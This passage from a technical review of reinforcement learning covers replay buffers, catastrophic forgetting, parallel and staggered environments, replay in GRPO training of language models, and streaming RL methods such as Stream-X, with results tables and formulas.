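- Choosing episodes about which the model was uncertain did very badly.
- Choosing rewarding episodes was no better than random draws.
- Coverage reduced forgetting but did not always improve overall performance.
- Filling half of each batch with mostly recent data had inconsistent effects.

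Reservoir sampling did not prevent forgetting when the agent trained much longer on one task than on another. With a replay buffer that held 400,000 steps, an agent trained for 400,000 steps on one task and 2.4 million on the next forgot the first task, whether the buffer used reservoir sampling or coverage to choose what to keep. Old data can also interfere with new learning. If the goal moves within the same maze, the stored rewards contradict the new ones, and reservoir sampling keeps the contradictory data longer than an ordinary buffer would.

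ARROW, a 2026 method, combines the two kinds of storage for DreamerV3. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, split a budget of about 524,000 observations equally between a first-in, first-out buffer and a reservoir, both of which hold unbroken stretches of 512 steps. They trained agents on six Atari games in sequence and scaled the scores so that 0 means random play and 1 means the level ARROW reaches when it trains on that game alone. Forgetting is the fall in this score between the end of a game's own training and the end of the whole run. Forward transfer compares how well the agent learns a new game with how well it learns the same game alone, so a negative value means that earlier training or stored data slowed it down. The medians over five seeds were:

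| Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no reservoir | 2.263 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| ARROW, one quarter reservoir | 0.341 | −0.087 | 1.256 |
| ARROW, half reservoir | 0.115 | −0.190 | 0.553 |
| ARROW, three quarters reservoir | 0.019 | −0.470 | 0.711 |
| SAC variant, no reservoir | 0.192 | −0.273 | −0.010 |

A larger reservoir reduced forgetting but slowed new learning. The final score did not rise steadily with reservoir size, though the results varied so much between seeds that the best split is uncertain. The SAC variant forgot little only because it had barely learned the games, so a low forgetting score is hard to interpret without the final score.

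The twentyfold difference in forgetting between DreamerV3 and ARROW overstates ARROW's usual benefit. DreamerV3's forgetting could exceed 1 because it scored far above the reference level on some games before its performance collapsed. With the games in reverse order, forgetting was 0.893 for DreamerV3 and 0.264 for ARROW, a threefold difference. DreamerV3 still lost nearly all its performance in that order, finishing with an average score of 0.012.

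On six variants of a single platform game, where skills carry over, the benefit was smaller. With the variants in their default order, ARROW forgot less (0.154 against 0.416) but finished with a lower average score (0.672 against 0.847). Alyahya and colleagues accept that any fixed-size buffer must eventually lose experience from tasks the agent never revisits. Their Atari results also depend on a reward scale for each game, which they set in advance from single-game runs.

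### Forgetting with every transition kept

An agent can forget even when it discards none of its experience, and better storage cannot help in that case. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 with an unlimited buffer on four small maze tasks in sequence. All three runs failed on the same task, a crossing problem, with final returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 out of 1.

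Nijjer then examined the parts of the agent separately and found that only the policy had deteriorated. The world model still distinguished successful from unsuccessful steps in the crossing task as well as it had at the end of training on that task. The value estimates and the predictions of when an episode would end were also intact.

To test this, Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the policy on imagined trajectories from the crossing task, without any new experience. The usual RL updates did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, and in one run they also ruined performance on another task. Imitation learning restored the skill in all three, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates. In this method, the current policy generated imagined trajectories, the world model scored them, and the policy was trained to copy the best quarter.

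Nijjer turned this into a training method called dream rehearsal. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent makes 50 such imitation updates for each earlier task, starting from stored states. All three runs retained all four tasks, and in a further experiment all three retained eight. Imitating successful real episodes from the buffer also passed on all four tasks, but the crossing task ended at 0.684 on average, compared with 0.815 for dream rehearsal.

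The scoring rule proved to be the difficult part. Imagined trajectories can continue past the point where an episode would have ended, and in a task with lava the first version credited them with value after the agent had died. Between 10% and 38% of the trajectories it chose to copy ended in lava. The corrected rule counts each predicted reward $r_t$ only in proportion to $p_t$, the predicted probability that the episode has lasted until step $t$:

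$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t p_t r_t, \qquad \text{score} = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[R > 0.3] + R + \gamma^H p_H V(s_H).$$

Here $H$ is the length of the imagined trajectory, 15 steps. The bonus of 10 ranks every trajectory that reaches a reward above those that only have a high estimated value at the end. In the three runs of the lava task, the share of later evaluations in which the agent stayed above the passing mark rose from 27%, 19% and 42% to 95%, 100% and 67%.

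These results come from three runs of a fairly small agent on grid mazes, and Nijjer does not know why the RL updates failed. Possible causes include overoptimistic value estimates and noisy policy gradients that disturb shared weights, but neither has been tested. Drama's forgetting on the parking tasks shows that a world model alone does not prevent the problem, but no one has yet checked whether its policy or its world model was responsible.

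## Decorrelating data with many environments at once

A replay buffer mixes experience from different times. An agent that trains in a simulator can instead run many copies of the environment at once and average over their samples. While one copy is in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, others can be in the second or the fifth. Samples within each copy are as correlated as before, but samples from copies that started independently are independent of one another.

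### What averaging over copies does

Suppose $M$ copies follow the same policy and each contributes $K$ consecutive samples to a batch. The variance of the batch average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{MK}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)\rho_k\right].$$

The bracket is the same as for a single trajectory of length $K$, so adding copies does nothing about the correlation within each one. It divides the variance by $M$ whatever the bracket is. At $K = 1$ the variance is $\sigma^2/M$ at every step, even if each copy's state barely changes from one step to the next. For a batch of 2,048 samples and the correlation of $0.99^k$ used earlier, the formula gives:

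| Copies × steps from each | Effective sample size | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2,048 | 10.8 | 0.30σ |
| 16 × 128 | 23.5 | 0.21σ |
| 256 × 8 | 263 | 0.06σ |
| 2,048 × 1 | 2,048 | 0.02σ |

Unlike replay, which leaves the total covariance unchanged, $M$ parallel copies divide the covariance at every lag by $M$, but only because they take $M$ times as many environment steps. In the earlier example of a single value with a learning rate of 0.1, the variance was 91% of a single target's when the targets came from one trajectory. Averaging the targets of 16 copies lowers this to 5.7%. The bias of constant-step learning also shrinks roughly $M$-fold, since each copy's past accounts for only $1/M$ of the weights' movement.

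### What is lost when the copies stay in step

The table assumes that every copy starts from a state drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution, but programs often start all copies at the beginning of an episode. If the agent needs 450 steps to leave the first room and each batch takes 8 steps from each copy, the first 56 batches contain only data from the first room, whether there are 16 copies or 4,096.

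To see the effect on noise, suppose that a share $c$ of the variance of an update depends only on how far into the episode the agent is. Copies that are always at the same point share this part, so averaging removes only the rest:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \sigma^2\left[c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right].$$

At $c = 0.1$, 16 copies are equivalent to 6.4 independent samples and 4,096 copies to about 10, which is the limit for any number of copies. If the copies are spread evenly over the episode instead, the shared part cancels and the variance is $(1-c)\sigma^2/M$, slightly lower than with independent starts.

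Starting all the environments in the same state also removes the gain in coverage. In the earlier chain with a common and a rare state, one run of 2,048 steps misses the rare state 12% of the time. Sixteen runs of 128 steps all miss it 2.4% of the time if they start independently from the long-run distribution, but 13% of the time if they all start in the common state.

### A3C and PPO

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which a team led by Mnih introduced in 2016, made parallel copies of the environment a standard alternative to replay. Several processor threads each run their own copy. A thread plays a few steps, computes a gradient from them and applies it to shared weights without waiting for the others. Successive updates therefore come from different copies, and the averaging happens over a run of updates instead of within one batch. Because the data are only a few updates old,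 the method can use policy gradients. Its synchronous version, A2C, waits for all copies and averages their gradients.

PPO also waits for all copies, but it makes more use of each batch. It collects $K$ steps from each of $N$ copies, shuffles the $N \times K$ transitions, splits them into minibatches and goes through the whole set several times before discarding it. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. To limit the resulting error, PPO clips the likelihood ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$ and maximises

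$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less probable, that transition stops pushing the policy further.

Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated robot to stack cubes using 4,096 copies of the environment and 8 steps per copy in each batch. Each batch holds 32,768 transitions, from which PPO makes 128 updates in minibatches of 1,024. An episode lasts 100 steps, so if all copies start together, each batch covers only 8% of the episode, and shuffling cannot add data from the rest. Successive batches move through the episode from beginning to end, then return to the start when all copies restart.

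### Staggered resets

To fix this, Bharthulwar and colleagues start the copies at different points in the episode. They divide the copies into about $H/K$ groups, where $H$ is the length of an episode. Before training begins, they advance the groups by 0, $K$, $2K$ steps and so on, using random actions or the untrained policy. From then on, each group restarts at a different time, so every batch contains early, middle and late parts of the episode.

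They measured the harm from synchronised copies in a toy task, a chain of levels with one correct action out of 20 at each level. The experiment used 512 copies of the environment, 5 steps per update and episodes of 200 steps, so synchronised copies all restarted together every 40 updates. At each restart, the squared error of the value estimates jumped to more than 80, while with staggered copies it never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy on a level fell on average 0.21 below its earlier peak with synchronised copies and 0.015 with staggered ones. Using hundreds of copies made each gradient less noisy, but because the synchronised copies were all at the same level, the network still overwrote what it had learned about the other levels.

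On the cube-stacking task, the researchers varied the number of steps per copy and ran three seeds for each setting, with 100 million steps per run:

| Steps per copy | Final reward, synchronised | Final reward, staggered | Million steps to 75% success, synchronised | Million steps to 75% success, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 | not reached | not reached |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
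| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Staggering more than halved the data needed at 8 steps per copy, but from 16 steps on it made almost no difference to that amount or to the final reward. At 100 steps each batch contains whole episodes, so the two methods are the same. Longer rollouts therefore also solve the problem of synchronised copies, but they make learning slower because the agent updates less often. With 4 steps or fewer, even staggered copies never reached 75% success, probably because the advantage estimates then depend almost entirely on bootstrapping.

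With synchronised copies, the time to reach 70% success on cube stacking stopped improving beyond about 1,024 copies, and on a humanoid box-carrying task it rose sharply at 6,144. With staggered copies, the time kept falling throughout the tested range, which extended past 6,000 copies. This fits the formula, which suggests that once the shared part of the variance dominates, extra copies use computing time without making the gradient more accurate.

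In some tasks, the copies desynchronise on their own. On a humanoid walking task, where robots fall over at unpredictable times, staggering the copies made no clear difference. In the toy task, however, randomising the starting level helped synchronised copies only slightly.

### Q-learning without a buffer or a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, tested whether parallel copies can also replace the buffer in Q-learning. Their algorithm, PQN (parallelised Q-network), runs many copies for a short stretch, trains on that data in shuffled minibatches and discards it. It has no target network. Its targets work backwards from the end of the stretch and mix observed rewards with the agent's own estimates:

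$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_b Q(s_{t+1}, b)\right].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary Q-learning target. On a set of ten Atari games, $\lambda = 0.65$ was clearly best.

In place of the target network, PQN relies on layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which shifts and rescales the outputs of a layer so that they always have zero mean and about the same length. To see why this helps, take any direction in which the weights might move, and let $g(s)$ be the resulting rate of change in the estimate for $s$. Apart from a part that comes from the network's curvature, TD learning is stable if

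$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[g(s')\,g(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s)^2\right] < 0$$

in every direction. The first term measures how much the targets move, and the second how much the estimates themselves move. With on-policy data, $s$ and $s'$ have the same long-run distribution, so the first term is at most $\gamma$ times the second. Off-policy data can lead to next states that the agent rarely trains on, where $g(s')$ may be very large, and then the targets run away from the estimates.

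LayerNorm limits the size of $g(s')$ in the directions that belong to the last layer. Since $\gamma\, g(s')g(s) - g(s)^2$ cannot exceed $\gamma^2 g(s')^2/4$ for any $g(s)$, this limit also bounds the instability from the last layer, regardless of which policy collected the data. A small penalty on the last layer's weights cancels what remains. The instability from the other weights and from the curvature shrinks as the network gets wider.

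Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning then converges for a sufficiently wide network. The theorem also covers data from a single correlated trajectory, so stability doesn't depend on having many copies of the environment. But it assumes a fixed sampling distribution, shrinking step sizes and bounded weights, and it doesn't guarantee that the learned values are accurate.

In the experiments, LayerNorm without the penalty was enough everywhere except on Baird's counterexample. On the ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. After the same number of frames, it beat two improved versions of DQN, using 780,000 gradient updates compared with their 12.5 million. Over the full set of 57 games, PQN needed more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score, but was about 50 times faster in clock time. It reached human level in 40 of the 57 games.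 It did worst in games where rewards are hard to find, which the researchers attribute to its simple random exploration.

They also added a standard buffer of a million transitions to PQN. The final score was the same, but training took about six times as long because the program had to keep reading from the buffer, which held about 30 gigabytes. This suggests that a buffer is unnecessary for final performance when many copies of the environment supply fresh data and normalisation keeps the values stable. We can conclude little from this about the value of reusing data when data are hard to collect, because simulated steps take almost no time to generate here. PQN has since become a starting point for other work, including *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which changes how the network processes images.

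### When there is only one environment

Parallel copies require a simulator or many identical machines. One robot taking 15 steps a second would need about 36 minutes to collect the 32,768 transitions that 4,096 simulated copies produce in 8 steps, and they would all come from a single trajectory. Its starting points could not be staggered either, because nobody can put the robot in the middle of a task thousands of times. A live system, such as the cooling plant of one building, has the same limits, and its operator may not be able to restart it. Training in a simulator first helps only as far as the simulator resembles the real system. Otherwise the agent has to use replay or an update rule that tolerates correlated data.

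### Prompts as parallel environments

Reinforcement learning of language models relies heavily on parallel data. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The only reward usually comes from checking the finished answer. Each prompt in a batch acts as a separate environment. A batch normally contains complete answers to randomly chosen prompts, so it covers every stage of the episode and avoids the synchronisation problem.

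Some correlation remains. The most common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the others. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so whatever all the gradients have in common cancels. Even so, all eight answers teach the model about the same problem. If the updates from two answers to one prompt have correlation $r$, a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ answers each has variance

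$$\frac{\sigma^2}{PG}\left[1+(G-1)\,r\right].$$

With 512 prompts, 16 answers each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 8,192 answers are worth about 3,300 independent ones. Spreading the same number of answers over more prompts makes the data more varied but the baseline worse. Counting tokens would be even more misleading than counting answers, because a 3,000-token answer gets only one reward and GRPO gives all its tokens the same advantage.

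Long agent runs make the data in a batch more correlated again. A model that fixes a bug by reading files and running tests may take hundreds of steps in one code repository, and each step's input contains nearly all the text of the step before. If a run takes 300,000 tokens instead of 3,000, a batch with the same number of tokens as 8,192 short answers holds only about 82 runs. The batch then contains far fewer independent situations, much like one collected from a few long stays in rooms of a game.

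### Why most language-model training is on-policy

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on LLMs as almost entirely on-policy. One reason is that fresh data are relatively easy to collect, since producing a new answer requires only running the model, with no robot or outside environment. Generating answers still takes the largest share of compute in GRPO training, which is a reason to reuse them.

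Correcting for old answers is difficult because each answer is a long sequence of actions. The exact correction takes the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the old model, and multiplies these ratios over the whole answer. Over 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if the current model makes each token only 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 1% less likely. GRPO therefore uses each token's ratio separately and clips it, which keeps updates small but ignores how likely the current model is to write the preceding text.

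On-policy training is also less strict than the name suggests. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) point out in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that standard implementations typically make about four updates on each batch of answers before generating more, so the later updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model.

### Adding replay to language-model training

Most work on replay for language models aims to save computation or to recover rare successes. Decorrelation is a smaller concern, because fresh batches already contain many unrelated prompts.

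Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, trained a model in the ordinary way, then had it write 64 answers to every question and stored the correct ones. They restarted training from the original model, adding 2 stored answers to the 16 fresh ones for each question. Replay can therefore supply correct answers that the current policy doesn't produce. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, the two stored ones get an advantage of 2.83 and the wrong ones −0.35, so the question still contributes to training.

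For a model with 7 billion parameters, the best accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025 and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023. Training reached the baseline's peak on AIME 2024 after 135 steps instead of 380, not counting the 400-step run that produced the stored answers. Adding wrong answers to the store brought no measurable gain. The objective, as Zhang and colleagues write it, compares the current policy with that of the previous iteration, even for stored answers. This limits the size of the updates but does not correct for the fact that a different model generated those answers.

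*Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMix, which trains on a mixture of current answers and answers from earlier in the same run, and makes more updates per answer. To limit the drift that old data can cause, it penalises departures from both the original model and the previous version. Partway through, it makes the current model the new reference and returns to on-policy training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after generating 79,000 answers, while DeepScaleR, an on-policy model, had reached 52.14% with 2.5 million. The switch back suggests that old data are most useful early in training. Heavily off-policy training also made the models favour shorter answers and stop checking their own reasoning.

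Later experiments show that simple replay often fails. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, compared GRPO with two kinds of replay on three sizes of the Qwen3 model. The simple version pools fresh and stored answers and draws each batch from the pool uniformly. Their own version keeps every fresh answer in the batch and adds half as many stored ones, favouring answers with large advantages, such as the only correct one in its group. It deletes anything older than 10 training steps. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds, was:

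| Model size (parameters) | No replay | Simple replay | Yoo and colleagues' replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.18% | 11.30% | 11.79% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.86% | 15.77% | 16.46% |
| 4 billion | 27.77% | 26.94% | 29.43% |

The largest model gained 1.66 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.25 between seeds, and a single run with 8 billion parameters showed no gain. Part of the improvement also comes from training on more tokens per step. When the number of trained tokens was equal, the 4-billion-parameter model led by 0.75 points on the four competition benchmarks, though it had seen 14% fewer prompts.

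Yoo and colleagues varied the age limit on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with one seed. Average accuracy was 16.49% with a limit of 1 step, 16.58% with 10 and 15.28% with 60, compared with 15.75% without replay. Answers from the previous step gave nearly the whole gain in average accuracy, which suggests that reuse is the main benefit. A longer limit helped the model solve more problems at least once in several attempts. The method computes the ratio between the current model's probability for each answer and the probability stored when the answer was written. It clips this ratio but does not correct the remaining bias. The researchers did not test the method on agent tasks with many steps.

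Tian and colleagues found that training on much older data can be safe if the program removes the harmful part. Their method, μ-GRPO, generates one very large set of answers, makes 1,024 updates on it and repeats this four times. The usual clipping discarded too many updates, so the model soon stopped improving. When they relaxed the limits on the ratio to 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

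They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers. Training makes these answers less probable, until the current model would almost never write some token in them. The tokens after that point still look ordinary individually, so GRPO keeps training on them, although the current model would hardly ever reach them. Removing only the improbable tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the ordinary tokens that followed did. The final method, μ-GRPO, drops a low-scoring answer entirely once any of its tokens falls below a tiny fraction of its original probability, such as one ten-thousandth. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and trained about 1.5 times as fast on average. It is faster because it switches less often between generating and training, not because it reuses answers more.

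*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) reports that a well-designed buffer can greatly reduce the computation used to generate answers without lowering final performance. According to Yoo and colleagues, this method samples from a first-in, first-out buffer and corrects with likelihood ratios instead of keeping a fresh batch in every update. *ReFlow* (2026) finds that replay reduces gradient variance when generation and training run at the same time, but does not by itself guarantee better training overall.

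*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a method that avoids most of the correction problem. The model is given the first part of an old successful solution and writes the rest, so the actions it learns from come from the current policy. As with staggered resets, the model starts partway through an episode, which makes hard problems easier to finish and gives it rewards to learn from.

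## Learning from each transition once, without a buffer

A single robot cannot collect data from thousands of parallel copies of itself, and a small one may lack the memory to store a million transitions. Streaming learning requires neither, because the agent discards each transition after one update, but deep RL largely abandoned the approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates*, a 2024 workshop paper, attributes this more to instability than to wasted data, the usual explanation. If that is right, a streaming agent mainly needs updates that cannot destabilize the network, and could learn from correlated data in its natural order.

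### The stream barrier

Elsayed and colleagues use the term "stream barrier" for the failure of deep RL algorithms to learn stably from a stream without stored transitions, even after tuning. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they cut the buffers of DQN, SAC and PPO to one transition and made each algorithm update on it immediately, naming these versions DQN1, SAC1 and PPO1. They also tested Q-learning and an incremental actor-critic, which were already streaming algorithms, using deep networks in place of tables.

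The tests covered 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. To rule out poor tuning, the researchers tried 30 configurations of each algorithm on every task, with three runs per configuration, and used the best one for 30 longer runs. A score of 0 means random play or worse, and 1 means the best average return that any of the compared methods reached on that task. The median scores were:

| Tasks | Algorithm | Stored transitions | Median score |
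|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
| Atari | DQN1 | 1 | below 0.001 |
| Atari | Q-learning | none | 0.148 |
| Atari | Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 |
| Control | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1,000,000 or 2,048 | 1.0 |
| Control | SAC1 | 1 | 0.044 |
| Control | PPO1 | 1 | 0.072 |
| Control | Incremental actor-critic | none | 0.003 |
| Control | Stream-RAC | none | 0.519 |

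The researchers developed Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC and used one configuration for all Atari games and one for all control tasks. The incremental actor-critic diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks even with its best configuration.

The researchers then varied the buffer size from one transition to a million for DQN and SAC, and PPO's rollout length from one step to 100,000. Median scores stayed low for small and moderate buffers and recovered only with large ones, though not always steadily. Small buffers probably help little because their transitions are so similar. At 15 steps a second, a buffer of 100 transitions covers less than seven seconds of play.

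The sweep shows that these algorithms depend on stored experience, but it doesn't show why, because cutting the buffer to one transition removes random ordering, reuse and batch averaging at once, as DQN's original ablation did.

### How Stream-X works

Stream-X is a set of additions to ordinary streaming algorithms. Of its versions, Stream-Q and Stream-SARSA learn action values, Stream-AC learns state values and a policy, and Stream-RAC improves its policy by following the gradient of its action values.

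Most versions use an eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + \nabla_w V_w(s_t), \qquad u_t = \delta_t z_t .$$

The agent updates its weights in the direction $u_t$, so one TD error corrects the estimates for recent states as well as the current one. With the Stream-X settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the state one step back gets 79% of the current state's weight, and the state ten steps back gets about 10%. When the agent takes the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward therefore changes the estimates for many earlier states on the first pass, without the agent having to store them. Stream-Q clears the trace whenever the agent takes an exploratory action, because the rewards that follow no longer reflect its preferred policy.

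Traces also make updates larger. Neighbouring screens have nearly the same gradient, so after a long stay in one room the trace is about 4.8 times the current gradient (1/(1 − 0.792)).

Signal normalisation keeps the inputs and rewards on a steady scale. In a batch, an unusually large reward is averaged with 31 others, but a streaming agent feels its full effect. Stream-X subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation. It also divides each reward by the standard deviation of a discounted sum of past rewards:

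$$U_t = \gamma U_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \bar r_t = \frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_U^2 + \varepsilon}} .$$

The standard deviation of the return would be a more natural scale, since returns determine the size of the values, but the agent cannot know future rewards. Elsayed and colleagues prove that $U$ and the return have the same variance over a whole episode if the episode length is fixed and the reward statistics do not change with time.

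Layer normalisation, which PQN also uses, counters drift in the inputs to hidden units as the agent moves between different kinds of situation. Sparse initialisation sets about 95% of the weights to zero but leaves them all trainable. Each early update then affects fewer connections, which can reduce interference between dissimilar states.

The last part limits the update itself. For each weight, an optimiser called StreamingOptimizer keeps a slowly decaying maximum of past update sizes and divides by it:

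$$v_t = \max\left(\beta v_{t-1}, |u_t|\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\frac{u_t}{v_t+\varepsilon} .$$

Since $v_t$ is never smaller than $|u_t|$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step. RMSProp, a common optimiser that divides by a running average of gradient sizes, has a much looser limit. If a weight's updates have long had a size of 0.01 and one of size 1 arrives, RMSProp with a decay rate of 0.999 moves the weight by about $30\alpha$, because the average grows much less than the update size does.

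This protection also slows learning after the jump. At the prescribed $\beta = 0.99995$, the maximum takes 13,863 steps to halve, or about 15 minutes of play. Ordinary updates of size 0.01 therefore move the weight by only 0.01α just after the jump and about 0.02α 15 minutes later.

### What changed since 2024

The 2024 version of Stream-X used a different optimiser, Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD). Overshooting here means an update so large that it carries an estimate past its target. ObGD shrinks the step size for the whole network at once:

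$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{\max\left(1,\; \alpha\kappa\max(1,|\delta_t|)\,\lVert z_t\rVert_1\right)} .$$

The term $\lVert z_t\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of the trace over all weights, so it grows with the size of the network. In a network with twice as many equally active weights, each weight moves half as far once the limit applies. StreamingOptimizer avoids this by treating each weight separately.

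The old initialisation set the same share of each unit's incoming weights to zero and rounded up, so a unit with ten inputs lost all ten at 95% sparsity. As a result, the network's output did not depend on the observation at the start of training. The new version spreads a fixed number of non-zero weights across the layers and gives layers with few inputs a larger share.

Most later studies compare against the 2024 version, so their results do not necessarily carry over to the current algorithms.

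### Results and ablations

On Atari, Stream-SARSA's median of 0.975 was well above the 0.662 of DQN with a million transitions. On control tasks, Stream-RAC scored about half as high as the batch methods, although the batch score is the better of SAC's and PPO's for each task. The researchers developed the control recipe on five of the 50 tasks, but they chose the Atari settings on MinAtar, a set of simplified games, and did not retune them for Atari.

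The comparison with DQN does not isolate the effect of the buffer. DQN1, for example, learns from rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1, while the Stream-X algorithms rescale rewards, which preserves their relative sizes. DQN also dates from 2015, and Rainbow and its successors have long outperformed it.

To test the parts, the researchers removed one at a time from Stream-AC and Stream-Q, with 30 runs per variant. The effect depended on the task:

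- On the Humanoid walking task, layer normalisation and observation normalisation were critical.
- On Ant, a four-legged robot, performance collapsed without StreamingOptimizer.
- In *Frostbite*, removing layer normalisation, observation normalisation, reward scaling or traces did severe damage.
- In *Enduro*, only the removal of StreamingOptimizer made much difference.

The researchers do not claim that every part is necessary or that no other combination would work.

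Stream-Q also ran on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory, where it learned a small version of *Pong* from pixels. Its win rate against a scripted opponent rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. The agent's weights, traces and running statistics used about 70 KB, whereas storing a million frames of the same game would take about 1 GB.

### A floor that changes friction

An agent without a buffer has no old data that could mislead it when its environment changes. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on the Ant robot by switching the floor between high friction (2.0) and very low friction (0.02) every 2 million steps, without telling the agent. They ran each algorithm 60 times for 20 million steps per run, so the agent experienced each friction level five times in a run.

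Each time Stream-AC revisited a floor, it did at least as well as on its previous visit. Its average return late in each visit rose by about 850 on the high-friction floor and 1,000 on the slippery one between the first visit and the fifth. SAC, with a buffer of a million transitions, learned well until the floor first changed, then collapsed and never recovered. PPO did not collapse, but it did not improve the way Stream-AC did.

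Stale data cannot fully explain SAC's failure. SAC stores one transition per step, so a million steps after each floor change, halfway through the visit, its buffer contains only data from the new floor. Performance still stayed low. Smaller buffers, from 1 to 100,000 transitions, helped in some phases, but none brought lasting recovery. Loss of plasticity is a possible cause, though the researchers say their return curves do not establish it.

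They also do not show whether Stream-AC kept what it had learned about each floor or relearned it quickly. The test does not show how much of its advantage came from avoiding replay and how much from the other parts of Stream-X. Testing a SAC agent with the same normalisation and bounded updates would help to separate these two effects.

### Choosing the step by its effect on the output

Bounding how far each weight moves does not determine how far the network's output moves. Suppose the squared length of the gradient is 1 in one state and 300 in another. A step size of 0.01 removes 1% of the error in the first state, but in the second it turns an error of 1 into an error of −2.

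Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose the desired change in output first and then work out the step size. For TD learning without traces, they want each update to move the estimate a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way to its target, which requires

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\nabla_w V_w(s_t)\rVert^2} .$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, the error for each state in the example would fall by about 10%. The rule extends normalised least mean squares, an old signal processing method, to neural networks, where it holds only approximately.

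Traces complicate the calculation because one update changes the estimates for many recent states. Dividing by the squared length of the trace may seem natural, but it fails on correlated data. During a run of similar states, the gradients add up and the trace becomes about $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as long. The update then shrinks by that factor, or fivefold at $\lambda = 0.8$. Sharifnassab and colleagues instead set a target for the combined change over recent states:

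$$\sqrt{\sum_{\tau\le t}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-\tau}\left(V_{w_{t+1}}(s_\tau)-V_{w_t}(s_\tau)\right)^2}\;\approx\;\eta\,|\delta_t| .$$

For policies, they make the change in the log-probability of the chosen action proportional to the advantage divided by its recent average size. An action with an advantage of typical size therefore becomes more or less probable by about the same proportion each time. This sets the usual size of a policy change without imposing a hard limit.

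Their algorithms often matched agents that use batches or replay. They conclude that controlling the change in output can replace the averaging that replay provides. They acknowledge that a sample-dependent step size weights some states more than others. For policies, it can also favour some actions, which may change the average direction of learning.

The method controls an update's effect on the current state more tightly than its effect on other states. In the notation of the earlier section on interference, an update without traces shifts the estimate for another state $s'$ by about $\eta\,\delta_t\,k(s_t,s')/k(s_t,s_t)$. This is nearly as large as the shift at $s_t$ if the two states share most of their gradient. The next state usually shares most of its gradient with $s_t$, so the target also moves, and the TD error falls by much less than the fraction $\eta$.

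### Why ordinary DQN updates can work

If instability is the problem, established optimisers with the right settings might be enough to fix it. In *Revisiting Adam for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Luțu and Pascanu (2026) found that the updates of DQN and C51 perform well in the streaming setting. C51, a DQN variant that predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of one average value, was competitive with Stream-Q on 55 Atari games.

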